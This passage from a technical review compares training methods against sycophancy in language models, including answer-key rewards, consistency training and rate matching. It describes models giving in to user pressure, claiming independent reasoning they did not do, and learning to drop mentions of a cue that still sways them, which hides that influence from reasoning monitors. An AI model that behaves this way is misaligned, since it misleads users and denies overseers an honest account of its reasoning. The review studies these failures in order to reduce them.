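| Qwen3-4B, validation | 8.0 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, test | 13.7 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 12.3 |

The smaller model supports the claim better than Qwen3-4B, the model Wang and colleagues feature. The smaller model's clean test accuracy hardly changed (84.3% to 85.1%), but its accuracy with a wrong majority cue rose from 68.3% to 78.4%, and both gaps shrank on both sets of questions. For Qwen3-4B, only one of the four gaps shrank, from 13.7 to 8.6 points. If the scores are independent samples of 432 answers, that change has a standard error of roughly 3.6 points, so chance could account for it.

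Part of the 4B model's general improvement may come from learning to finish its responses. Training limited each response to 1,024 tokens, including reasoning, and Qwen3 models can reason for much longer. A response that stops before giving an answer is scored as wrong. Two results suggest that missing answers also affected the tests. Before training, the 1.7B model beat the 4B model on clean test prompts by more than seven points. And when Wang and colleagues put debiasing instructions before the questions, the 4B model's clean accuracy on the validation set fell from 66.2% to 40.9%, below the 50% expected from random guessing between two options. They say the instructions make the model reject helpful and harmful signals alike. But clean prompts contain no such signals, and unfinished or unreadable responses would more easily explain a score below chance.

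If that is right, reinforcement learning could have raised accuracy on every kind of prompt by teaching the model to reach an answer within the limit. It could also have raised the robustness rate, because the answers to the two versions of a question cannot match if either is missing. Counting unfinished responses before and after training would show how much of the gain came from finishing within the limit.

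### Transfer to other cues and tests

Wang and colleagues conclude that resistance to majority claims carries over to other persuasive text but not to the order of options. Authority cues are a fairly easy test of this, because the training templates for majority cues already included "Experts generally agree on X" and claims about what studies show. Even so, the result for Qwen3-4B is weak. The following table splits the switched answers by direction, using the same calculation as before and assuming that every response contained an answer.

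| Wrong cue | Right to cued wrong, before | Right to cued wrong, after | Wrong to right, before | Wrong to right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 21.7% | 10.6% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Authority | 17.7% | 18.0% | 13.8% | 9.2% |

For majority cues, training halved the number of answers that moved to the cued option, and the remaining switches are nearly balanced, as sampling noise would be. For authority cues, the share of answers moving to the cued option did not fall. Robustness rose from 68.5% to 72.9% only because fewer answers moved from wrong to right. An undirected robustness rate counts switches in either direction the same way, so it improved even though the net loss to the cue grew.

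The largest reported transfer is to distraction cues, where accuracy and robustness both rose by 39.1 points when the distracting detail accompanied the wrong option. The baseline for that gain is doubtful. The untrained 4B model's four distraction scores are 78.8%, 45.9%, 62.2% and 40.6% on the validation set and 78.8%, 45.9%, 62.1% and 40.6% on the test set, even though the two sets contain different questions from different subjects. In the ten-option version of MMLU-Pro, the same untrained model kept its answer 91.4% of the time when Wang and colleagues added a distraction, and answered 52.5% correctly. It would be strange for it to score lower with only two options. A copying error would explain these figures, and the 39.1-point gain should not count as evidence of transfer until someone has checked them.

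The results on the position test conflict. The advantage of having the correct option first grew from 45.5 to 49.5 points on the test set but shrank from 51.3 to 24.8 on the validation set. The trained model averaged 65.7% over the two positions on the test set, although it scored 84.4% on clean prompts with the same kind of options. Either the correct option must have come first in most clean prompts, or the position test must have differed in some other way. *Treat Bias as Noise*, a retitled version of the work listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, names authority, distraction and verbosity as the unseen biases in its abstract, but not position.

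Training made the 4B model less susceptible to wrong authority cues on other benchmarks, but did not eliminate their effect. Wang and colleagues tested it on MedQA, which contains medical examination questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Before training, the model answered 80.0% of clean HellaSwag prompts correctly, but only 26.5% when the prompt included a wrong authority cue, a line about expert opinion. After training, the figures were 85.0% and 43.0%, so the drop in accuracy shrank from 53.5 points to 42.0. On MedQA, the drop shrank from 33.0 points to 26.0.

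EIT also helped Llama-3.2-3B, a model from another family. Its accuracy with a wrong majority cue rose from 25.4% to 38.7%, and its clean accuracy rose from 60.6% to 64.0%. The trained Llama scored almost the same with all three kinds of wrong cue (38.7%, 38.3% and 38.7%). Mentioning an irrelevant hobby lowered its accuracy about as much as an expert's recommendation did, which suggests that it was reacting more to extra text around an option than to any claim of authority or popularity.

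### Comparison with other training methods

Wang and colleagues compare EIT with supervised fine-tuning and two older methods for handling misleading correlations. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) minimises the loss on whichever group of training data the model handles worst. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains the model to use features that support the same predictions in every group. The groups here were prompts with and without a cue. The following table shows results for Qwen3-4B, where the loss to a wrong cue is clean accuracy minus accuracy with the cue.

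| Method | Clean accuracy | Robustness, wrong majority cue | Loss, wrong majority cue | Loss, wrong authority cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 63.6% | 6.9 | 3.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 68.8% | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| GroupDRO | 81.9% | 74.0% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| IRM | 82.3% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| EIT | 84.4% | 80.0% | 1.1 | 8.8 |

EIT leads on the cue it was trained on, but its average of 78.2% over the three seeds is only two points above IRM's. On authority cues, IRM lost less than half as much accuracy as EIT. So EIT does not clearly transfer better than IRM, which has no penalty for following cues.

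Wang and colleagues see EIT as having an advantage over GroupDRO and IRM because those methods need group labels. But an experimenter who inserts the cues already has those labels. EIT needs more information than the labels, because its reward depends on whether each cue is right, and checking that requires both the cue's target and the answer key.

The supervised model's scores may not be fully comparable with the others, because Wang and colleagues probably tested it on a smaller set of questions. Its clean score of 82.0% does not correspond to any whole number of correct answers out of 432, and all of its test scores match multiples of 1/128 after rounding.

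### Whether the best policy ignores the cue

Balancing the cues isn't enough to make ignoring them the best policy, because the reward weights also affect how likely the cued answer must be to be correct before it is worth giving. In EIT, the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is 2.0 on adversarial prompts and 1.3 on supportive ones. The best policy therefore gives the cued answer only when it is more than 60.6% likely to be correct, which tilts the policy towards opposing the cue.

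The tilt arises because the adversarial weight of 0.5 counts twice in the adversarial gap, as a bonus for the right answer and as a deduction for the cued one, while the supportive weight of 0.3 counts once in the supportive gap. The gaps are equal only if the supportive weight is twice the adversarial weight. Keeping the adversarial weight at 0.5 would require a deduction of 1.0 for rejecting a right cue, and keeping the supportive weight at 0.3 would require an adversarial weight of 0.15.

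On the training subjects, ignoring the cue earned only slightly more reward than always rejecting it. The untrained 4B model answered 66.2% of clean validation questions correctly. Excluding the format bonus, a model that ignores the cue at that accuracy earns about 0.69 per prompt, one that always rejects the cue without reading the question earns 0.60, and one that always follows it earns 0.25.

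The tilt away from the cued answer is stronger with ten options. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 40% to the cued answer and 20% to its best alternative. The cued answer has an expected reward of 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.10. The alternative earns 1.5 if it is correct and loses 0.3 if the cued answer is correct, so its expected reward is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18. The policy that maximises reward therefore chooses the alternative, even though it is half as likely to be correct.

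With ten options, the fifty-fifty split makes the cue strong evidence for the option it names. If the cue names the correct option half the time and each wrong option equally often in the other half, the cued option has a 50% chance of being correct before the model reads the question, compared with about 5.6% for each of the others. To make the cue uninformative, anyone training directly on ten-option questions would have to make it correct in only one prompt out of ten. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by training on two-option questions, so their ten-option results test a model that learned from uninformative cues. On the ten-option questions, its robustness to wrong majority cues rose by only 2.8 points, from 84.4% to 87.2%, while its robustness to authority cues rose from 37.5% to 50.8%.

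The trained model still leaned towards the majority rather than opposing it, scoring 91.9% on the test set with a right cue and 84.4% with no cue. After 110 steps, training had pushed against an existing habit of following the majority but had not reached the policy that the reward favours. The tilt also depends on their software matching their stated objective, which does not divide by the standard deviation. With that division, the tilt would largely disappear.

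### What the penalty adds to a correct-answer reward

Two ablations test the parts of the design. One is the run described earlier, in which every training cue was wrong. Compared with that run, balanced training lowered robustness to wrong cues by about four points but raised robustness to right cues from 71.2% to 89.7%.

The other ablation removed terms from the reward. Without the cue term, robustness to wrong majority cues fell from 80.0% to 65.8%, close to the untrained model's score. With the correctness term alone, Wang and colleagues found no difference from the untrained model. This is surprising because, when cues are balanced, rewarding correct answers favours giving the likelier answer regardless of the cue, which is the behaviour they want.

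The explanation may lie in how quickly each reward changes a model that already follows cues. Let π be the probability that the model gives the cued answer and *q* the probability that this answer is correct, judging from the question. With gaps of *A* on adversarial prompts and *S* on supportive ones, the expected push on the log-odds of giving the cued answer is proportional to

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\bigl[\,qS-(1-q)A\,\bigr]$$

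The bracket takes these values under the two rewards.

| Chance that the cued answer is correct | Correct-answer reward | EIT reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.60 | −1.34 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.35 |
| 80% | +0.60 | +0.64 |

When the question gives the model no evidence about the answer, a correct-answer reward does not discourage following a balanced cue, because doing so is as good as any other guess. EIT discourages it even then. When the question gives evidence against the cue, EIT discourages following it more than twice as strongly as the correct-answer reward does, and when the question supports the cue, the two rewards are nearly the same. EIT's extra pressure against the cue makes its optimal policy wrong, but it could help the model unlearn an existing bias in a short run. If so, a longer run would take the model beyond ignoring the cue to answering against it on questions it finds hard.

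A simpler possibility is that the accuracy-only run trained on clean prompts. Wang and colleagues do not state which prompts it used. If they were clean, the model never had to choose between a cue and its own reasoning, and the result is not evidence about balanced cues. The run may also have failed to learn much. It showed no improvement, although rewarding correct answers to thousands of questions should at least have raised accuracy, as the full reward did on clean prompts. Wang and colleagues repeated only the full method with different seeds. In another experiment, one of those that score answers against the model's other samples, a comparison run with a correct-answer reward did reduce sycophancy.

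A fairer test would train every version on the same balanced prompts with several seeds and include a version with weights of 0.5 and 1.0. That version has equal gaps of 2.0, so it applies strong pressure without favouring opposition. If it matched EIT, the size of the reward would explain the benefit, whereas a result still near 66% would mean that the tilt towards opposition explains it. For now, the evidence that a following penalty adds anything on balanced prompts is a 14-point difference in one ablation on one model.

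### What the reasoning traces show

Wang and colleagues also examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They sampled about 50 traces per method and counted how many contained each of four features.

| Feature of the trace | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | EIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses relevant subject knowledge | 34% | 12% | 87% |
| Carries out a calculation or derivation | 45% | 12% | 91% |
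| Notes the cue and gives reasons for rejecting it | 8% | 5% | 78% |
| Claims to be thinking independently | 15% | 89% | 72% |

They call the supervised model's pattern "performative independence". In one example, the prompt asked for the smallest perfect square with three different prime factors, and the cue pointed to the correct answer, 900. The supervised model wrote "I should not let popular opinion influence my judgment" and chose 100 without factorising anything. The EIT model multiplied the squares of 2, 3 and 5 to get 900 and noted that 100 has only two prime factors. The example also shows that a model's statement of independence is poor evidence of independence, because the supervised model made such a statement while rejecting a correct answer.

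In the three majority-cue examples that Wang and colleagues print, the supervised model says it is not relying on popular opinion and rejects a correct cue. In three of the authority examples, it accepts a wrong cue and says that the cue agrees with its own analysis. It uses nearly the same sentences each time, so it may have copied stock phrases from its training examples. Better demonstrations, with worked solutions, might have produced a different model. Wang and colleagues treat their explanation as suggestive because EIT and supervised fine-tuning differ in more than the reward.

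The counts are rough. Percentages such as 45% and 91% can't come from exactly 50 traces, because each trace would count for two percentage points. The 78% rate of reasoned rejection implies that most of the sampled EIT traces came from adversarial prompts, since a model that answers correctly has no reason to reject a correct cue. The untrained model's printed response to a question about whether moving clocks run slower or faster closely resembles its response to a different question with different options, which suggests that someone edited at least one of them for presentation.

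A trace can also contain subject knowledge without sound reasoning. One question was whether the clocks on a spaceship passing Earth appear to run slow from Earth or from the Moon, with an authority cue for the Moon. The EIT model chose Earth, the keyed answer, and dismissed the Moon as "not part of the same frame of reference". But the Moon moves so slowly relative to Earth that an observer there would see almost exactly the same slowing. The reward scored only the final answer and its format, so it would have reinforced this argument as strongly as a valid one.

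## Rewarding the same answers with and without the cue

EIT needs an answer key to score a response. Consistency training does without one because it compares the model with itself. In *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, sycophancy is a failure of invariance. The requirement is

$$f(g(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

where *x* is the clean prompt, *g* adds the cue and *f* is the model's behaviour. The model's own answer to the clean prompt becomes the standard, whether or not it is true. This extends training to questions that nobody can mark, but it also builds the model's mistakes into the standard.

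### Copying the clean response

Early versions of this approach used supervised fine-tuning. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) sampled GPT-3.5 Turbo's step-by-step response to a clean prompt, added a cue to the prompt, and fine-tuned the model to give the original response anyway. They call this bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). The cue named an option at random, so it was right no more often than a guess. This avoids the problem that a fifty-fifty split causes on questions with many options.

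They trained on one type of cue, an answer suggested by the user, and tested nine types on different question sets. For most types, they measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue pointed to it, which equals the towards-bias switch rate minus the away-from-bias rate. For the "Are you sure?" and option-order cues, they counted changed answers. They trained the control model on its own responses to clean prompts.

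| Cue | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| Example with a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Planted earlier answer | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of the options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained types | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The effect fell by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the others. The control accounts for 5 of the 16 points in that average. BCT did not reduce the effect of option order. A likely reason, given by Chua and colleagues, is that the options always come in some order, so there is no clean prompt to copy from. The training also lowered accuracy from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake.

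Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced activation consistency training (ACT) in 2025. ACT trains the model's internal activations on the cued prompt, rather than its output, to match the original model's activations on the clean prompt. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations over the tokens that both prompts share at the end. ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy by similar amounts in Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) added versions that match attention patterns or the hidden states of the feed-forward layers.

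A weakness of BCT is that the model learns from a fixed set of responses, which it might not have written itself when given the cued prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, let the model respond to the cued prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the clean prompt and assigns a probability to each token of that response. For token *y*ₜ the training reduces

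$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x)-\log \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

where π_θ is the model in training, π_T the frozen copy, x̃ the cued prompt and *x* the clean one. Across three models, the share of responses giving the cued wrong answer was 15.4% before training, 11.2% after the supervised version and 8.1% after this one. The supervised version also cost GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, 15 to 35 points on three general benchmarks, while the on-policy version stayed within about 7 points of the original.

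Both versions constrain the wording as well as the answer. The frozen copy's prompt doesn't include the cue, so the copy assigns a low probability to sentences such as "the user thinks it is C". Training therefore discourages the model from writing such sentences, even when the cue still influences it.

### Matching a rate

Imran and colleagues designed Rate Matching Consistency Training (RMCT) to constrain only the answer. It uses reinforcement learning and follows these steps for each question.

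1. The model produces *N* responses to the cued prompt and *N* to the clean prompt.
2. A program sets *T* to 1 for each response that gives the cued answer and to 0 for each response that does not.
3. The average of *T* over the cued prompt's responses is the rate *p*, and the average over the clean prompt's responses is the target rate *p*_ref.
4. Each response to the cued prompt receives the reward

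$$r_i=-(p-p_{\text{ref}})\,(T_i-p)$$

5. GRPO updates the model, with the usual KL penalty.

Suppose the model chooses the cued option in 70% of responses with the cue and 40% without it. A response giving the cued answer earns −0.3 × (1 − 0.7) = −0.09, and any other response earns −0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = +0.21. These rewards average to zero over the group, so subtracting the group's average leaves them unchanged. The update makes the cued answer less likely.

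The next table shows the same question at progressively lower rates. For comparison, the last column shows the advantage of a cued answer to a prompt with a wrong cue when the only reward term is a penalty of 0.5 for following the cue.

| Rate with cue | Rate without cue | RMCT reward, cued answer | RMCT reward, other answer | Advantage of cued answer, following penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | −0.09 | +0.21 | −0.15 |
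| 50% | 40% | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 20% | 40% | +0.16 | −0.04 | −0.40 |

When the model gives the cued answer 40% of the time, the rates with and without the cue match, and RMCT stops changing the model's behaviour. If the rate with the cue falls below 40%, the training signal reverses and raises it again. The penalty for following the cue, by contrast, keeps discouraging the cued answer until the model never gives it, which may teach the model to oppose cues in general.

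The formula follows from the aim of closing the gap between *p* and *p*_ref. With *p*_ref held fixed, the gradient of ½(*p* − *p*_ref)² is (*p* − *p*_ref)∇*p*, and ∇*p* is the average of (*T* − *p*)∇log π over the model's responses. Rewarding each response by −(*p* − *p*_ref)(*T* − *p*) therefore performs gradient descent on the squared gap. Estimating *p* from the same responses adds a bias of order 1/*N*, which is small at the 128 responses per prompt that Imran and colleagues use. With that many responses, it is also unlikely that all of them give the same answer, which would leave nothing to learn from. Even if the model follows the cue 90% of the time, all 128 responses will follow it in fewer than one in half a million groups.

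Dividing by the standard deviation would undermine this design, so the division should again be left out. Imran and colleagues put the responses to both prompts in one group and say that advantage normalisation proceeds as usual, which in the original GRPO includes the division. With only the reward above, the clean responses score zero and the standard deviation is proportional to the size of the gap, so dividing removes the gap's size and keeps only its sign. At rates of 70% with the cue and 40% without it, the advantages would be −0.93 for a cued answer and +2.16 for any other. At 41% and 40%, they would still be −1.70 and +1.18, although the undivided rewards are below 0.01. Two samples of 128 from a model with a true rate of 40% on both prompts typically differ by about six percentage points, so training would react to noise at full strength. These updates would cancel on average, but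 the model would not settle.

### The test on Humanity's Last Exam

Imran and colleagues compared RMCT with BCT on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The training cue was a short argument for a wrong option. The prompt attributed the argument to someone else and told the model not to be biased by it. They trained the models on questions from LogiQA and HellaSwag and tested them on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark. The test questions carried either the training cue or one of five others: a suggested answer, an irrelevant fact, a planted earlier answer, examples with wrong labels, and a black square that marks the right option in the examples but a wrong one in the test question.

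The table shows significant changes from the untrained model. "Mentions" is the share of responses that refer to the cue, counting only questions where adding the cue switched the answer to the cued option.

| Measure | Llama, BCT | Llama, RMCT | GPT-OSS, BCT | GPT-OSS, RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to the cued answer, trained cue | fell most | fell | fell most | fell |
| Switches to the cued answer, other cues | fell | fell equally | no clear change | fell |
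| Mentions, trained cue | fell | no clear change | fell | fell |
| Mentions, other cues | fell | no clear change | fell | rose |

BCT was stronger on the training cue, and RMCT transferred at least as well to the others. For GPT-OSS, the difference between the methods came mainly from the planted earlier answer, the only cue that involves a previous conversation turn. BCT significantly increased switching on that cue, whereas RMCT reduced it. In control runs that matched two copies of the clean prompt, the models stayed close to their original switch rates on most untrained cues, so ordinary drift from fine-tuning doesn't explain the results.

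RMCT needs few questions but many responses. It was trained on 64 questions, with two prompts per question and 128 responses per prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. BCT used 2,048 cued examples and the same number of general instructions, and in tuning runs it needed at least 2,000 cued examples to have a significant effect. RMCT took roughly four times as much compute as BCT.

The choice of test limits what can be learned about accuracy from the switch rates. Untrained Llama answered 13% of the questions correctly without the cue and GPT-OSS 11%, so only a small share of the switches can have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The rest replaced one wrong answer with another. The switch rates therefore measure the cue's influence mostly on questions where the model had little relevant knowledge. The significance tests also pool answers from three checkpoints, trained with different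 learning rates, and treat them as independent even though the checkpoints were tested on the same questions. The tests therefore probably overstate the certainty of small differences.

### Influence without mention

Monitoring a model's reasoning for bias depends on the model mentioning the cue when it matters. BCT makes such mentions rarer because its training targets come from prompts without a cue and never refer to one. The fine-tuning therefore discourages every mention, including an honest "the argument above persuades me". The control runs for BCT kept mentions near their original rate, so the consistency objective causes the drop.

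Mentions of the cue can become less frequent without the model concealing more. Some switches arise from random sampling, and an explanation of those needn't mention the cue because the cue didn't influence them. If training removes the switches caused by the cue and leaves the random ones, the rate of mentions among the remaining switches falls. This may explain part of the fall on the trained cue, but it can't easily explain the results for GPT-OSS on the untrained cues, where mentions fell even though BCT left the average amount of switching about the same.

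Chua and colleagues had seen little of this effect, because GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely admitted to being influenced even before training. They read 1,040 responses that gave the cued answer. For most cues, none of the responses acknowledged the influence. For suggested answers, the share that did fell from 4% before BCT to zero after it. Imran and colleagues use a looser standard, counting any text that would make no sense without the cue. A monitor who doesn't know the cue would miss some of these references.

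RMCT constrains the reasoning less because its reward depends only on the final answer. Two responses that end in the cued answer receive the same reward of −0.09, whether or not they quote the cue. EIT also scores only the final answer and format, and its traces often discussed the cue before rejecting it.

Training can still discourage mentions indirectly. If, among 100 responses with the rates of the worked example, 56 of the 70 that give the cued answer mention the cue and 6 of the other 30 do, then responses that mention it earn −0.061 on average and those that don't earn +0.099. Because the model writes its reasoning before its answer, the update can make it less likely to mention the cue, even when the cue then sways its answer. Imran and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Drori and colleagues, acknowledge this route and a second one, in which a habit learned for final answers spreads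 to the reasoning. A likely example in their results is the fall in GPT-OSS's mentions of the trained cue under RMCT. When they trained on two cue types together, RMCT again reduced mentions somewhat, though much less than BCT did.

### When the clean answer is wrong

If the cued option in the worked example is the correct one, RMCT lowers accuracy on that prompt from 70% to 40%. The reward does not depend on which answer is correct, so it removes the help of a right cue along with the harm of a wrong one. When cues are uninformative, both effects come from the same habit of following the cue, so a model cannot ignore the cue and keep the help. But a correct-answer reward would also correct the 60% of clean responses that are wrong, which consistency training cannot do. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, 2026) also uses a comparison with a baseline answer, but adds a separate term that rewards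 factual correctness.

The loss of helpful cues is large in practice. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares BCT, ACT, attention matching and RMCT by training Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions, each with a suggested answer. The suggested answer was correct for 239 of them. BCT used Gemma's own answer without the suggestion as the training target, and for 144 of those 239 questions this target disagreed with the correct suggestion.

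All four methods made both models follow wrong cues less. To test the effect on correct cues, the researchers took questions that a model got wrong without a cue and suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. Before training, the model followed each kind of cue on more than half of these questions. After training, it followed both far less often. Depending on the method, the drop for correct cues was between 2 points smaller and 7 points larger than the drop for wrong cues. Adding an answer key to BCT did not solve this. One variant kept correct targets, corrected a wrong target when the cue was right, and dropped the remaining questions. This reduced the loss of correct cues, but it also made the model less resistant to wrong ones.

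The position of the cue also mattered, because every training cue came before the question. When the test put the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT and attention matching reduced how often models followed wrong cues by less than a tenth, and BCT made Llama follow them more often than before training. Such training could miss cues like the Great Wall one, which comes after the options. RMCT on Llama depended least on position. Placing BCT's training cues at several positions extended its effect to cues at the end of the prompt, but on Llama this halved the effect for cues that came first.

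RMCT failed in a different way on Gemma, where the trained model answered D to 54% of clean questions. A model that always answers D is perfectly consistent, and it appears to resist every cue that names another letter. After correcting for this preference, Gupta and colleagues found that RMCT removed only 18% of following when the cue came just after the options, compared with 36% for BCT. Their models gave a letter without reasoning first, which is not the setting RMCT was designed for, but nothing in the reward prevents a model from drifting towards one letter.

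Imran and colleagues do provide an optional safeguard, an anchor reward for the clean responses:

$$r_i^{\text{anchor}}=-(p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{clean}}^{(0)})\,(T_i-p_{\text{clean}})$$

Here *p*⁽⁰⁾ is the rate at which the model gave that answer to the clean prompt before training. A growing preference for D would raise the rate on questions where D is the cued option and lower it on others, and the anchor would push against both changes. They set its weight to zero in all their experiments, arguing that the clean rate was unlikely to drift because the cues pointed to randomly chosen wrong options. Gemma's preference for D is a good reason to use the anchor, or at least to check how often the trained model gives each letter. The anchor can't correct a wrong clean answer, since it holds the model to its clean answer rates from before training.

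### Strengthening an existing fault

Consistency training can also worsen a fault the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to have a known fault, then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. To make models sycophantic, they trained them on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. They then tested the models with wrong proposals, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, which a model that had learned to confirm whatever the user proposed would accept.

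ACT increased the rate of sycophantic confirmations by 18.8 percentage points on average, and only 2 of 20 runs reduced it. BCT increased it by 10.0 points, but 7 of 20 runs reduced it and the result was not significant. Consistency training doesn't amplify every fault, since both methods sharply reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference between their result and earlier successes to the models' starting point. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary aligned models, whose clean responses were mostly free of sycophancy, whereas Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic and often gave sycophantic responses even to clean prompts. This explanation does not fully account for the example they print, in which the clean prompt asks only for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no proposal to agree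 with. The models may have carried into such answers the general style of validation and praise that the researchers observed in sycophantic outputs, but copying an agreeable tone is quite different from copying a false confirmation.

The danger looks smaller for ordinary chat models. In their Llama comparisons, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in base models and changed it by −0.2 points in instruction-tuned ones. The danger would be greater for a developer who applies consistency training before other training has made the clean responses trustworthy. Han and colleagues likewise say that their method requires the frozen copy to behave well on the clean prompt, since otherwise its scores are of little use for training.

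RMCT was not among the seven methods, but its reward suggests it would have a milder version of the problem. BCT raises the probability of the clean response, including any faults in it. RMCT gives no reward when a fault appears equally often on the clean and cued prompts, so it would leave that fault in place without directly strengthening it. But if the fault were more common on the clean prompt, RMCT would make it more common on the cued prompt too.

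### Requiring the right answer both times

A reward can require both invariance and correctness. *J1* (2025) trains language models as judges that decide which of two responses, *a* and *b*, is better. Judges tend to favour the response in a particular position, a bias that BCT could not reduce for lack of a clean prompt. The consistency reward in *J1* does not need one. The judge sees the same pair in both orders and receives a reward of 1 only if it picks the better response each time.

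The following table compares three judges, assuming that the two verdicts are independent samples.

| Judge | Correct-answer reward | Reward for agreeing with itself | Reward for being right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the worse response | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the better response 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Rewarding a judge only for giving the same answer with and without the cue would favour one that is always wrong. If only correctness counts, a judge that never reads the responses still gets half the reward. Only a reward that combines the two criteria gives both judges zero.

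The same rule could apply to cues, by showing each question once with a right cue and once with a wrong one and rewarding the model only if both answers are correct. A model that always follows or always opposes the cue gets one of the two wrong, so its reward is 0. Suppose the model has no idea which of two options is right. With a separate reward for each correct answer, following a cue that is right half the time would get as much reward on average as any other guess. Under the paired rule, giving the same option both times gets an average of 0.5, so it is better than following the cue. If the model gives one option a 55% chance of being right, its best policy is to choose that option both times.

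The paired rule gives the model a reason to ignore the cue even when the question doesn't help it choose an answer, without favouring opposition to the cue as EIT does. It can do this because it scores two responses together, whereas the bonuses and penalties considered earlier score one response at a time. It also works with ten options, even though a cue that is right half the time is then strong evidence, as long as a wrong cue is equally likely to name any of the wrong options.

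Rewarding a model only when it gets both prompts in a pair right requires an answer key and gives a weak signal at the start of training. A model that is right on 90% of supportive prompts and 10% of adversarial ones gets both right only 9% of the time, so nearly half of all groups of eight pairs would contain no success. A model that follows cues this strongly would first need some training with a correct-answer reward or with RMCT, which can use the gap between the two rates before the model has got a single pair right.

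## Separate rewards for resisting pressure and following evidence

A model that never changes its answer is safe from misleading cues but also ignores evidence that its answer is wrong. *Resist and Update* (2026) describes one such model, fine-tuned only on examples of resisting pressure. On 125 prompts that applied pressure in unfamiliar wording, it scored 1.0 for resistance, but its score for updating on evidence fell to 0.01. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) guards against this by adding preference examples in which the model accepts a valid correction.

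Mohsin and colleagues use a reward with separate terms for two faults, giving in to pressure and ignoring the evidence in the prompt. They argue that a reward model trained on human preferences gives both faults a single score. If a response agrees with the user, it can have either fault and still score as well as one whose agreement the evidence justifies.

### Two requirements and six prompts

Let *Q* be a question and *o* an opinion about it. One passage of evidence, *C*, supports *o*, and another, *C′*, supports its negation. *P*ⱼ is pressure at level *j*, such as a user's claim to be an expert, and ∅ means no pressure. Pressure independence requires, at every level,

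$$\pi(\cdot\mid P_j,C,Q)=\pi(\cdot\mid\varnothing,C,Q)$$

Evidence responsiveness requires

$$\pi(\cdot\mid P_j,C,Q)\neq\pi(\cdot\mid P_j,C',Q)$$

The second condition is weak, because a model that always contradicts the evidence also satisfies it. The reward has to supply the direction.

One of the training questions is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The supporting passage cites a Finnish pilot in which recipients reported higher wellbeing and worked as much as a control group. The opposing passage cites estimates that such programmes reduce labour supply by 10–15% and would cost $3 trillion a year. The user always favours a basic income and speaks as a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate.

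Combining two passages with three levels of pressure gives six prompts. The user's opinion fits the evidence in three (supportive prompts) and conflicts with it in three (adversarial prompts), so the cues are balanced. On the adversarial prompts, the untrained model told the laureate "you are absolutely right" and told the economist that both positions had validity.

The full dataset has 800 such groups, divided equally among mathematics, physics, opinion and political science. For each passage, a model also writes a baseline response of two or three sentences with no pressure in the prompt. Mohsin and colleagues then compare the two baselines in each group using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. They keep a group only if the NLI model gives at least a 40% probability of contradiction.

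### The five terms

In the table below, *b* is the baseline for the passage in the prompt and *y* is the response being scored. ent(*b*, *y*) is the probability that *b* entails *y*, and con(*b*, *y*) is the probability that *b* contradicts *y*.

| Term | Formula | What it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance, *R*_p | 1 − con(*b*, *y*) | Giving in to the user, without rewarding stubbornness |
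| Context fidelity, *R*_c | ent(*b*, *y*) | Ignoring the evidence |
| Position consistency, *R*_pos | ent(*b*, *y*) − con(*b*, *y*) on adversarial prompts, otherwise 0 | Neutral answers |
| Agreement penalty, *R*_g | 1 if *y* contains hedging language, plus ent(*o*, *y*) | Hedged agreement |
| Factual correctness, *R*_q | ent(*b*, *y*), in mathematics and physics only | Factual errors |

The total for factual questions is

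$$R=w_qR_q+w_cR_c+w_pR_p+w_{pos}R_{pos}-w_gR_g$$

For opinion questions, the reward omits *R*_q and adds its weight to the pressure-resistance term. Mohsin and colleagues chose the weights through ablations but did not publish them. The next table sets every weight to 1 and assumes that the NLI model always gives the correct label with full confidence.

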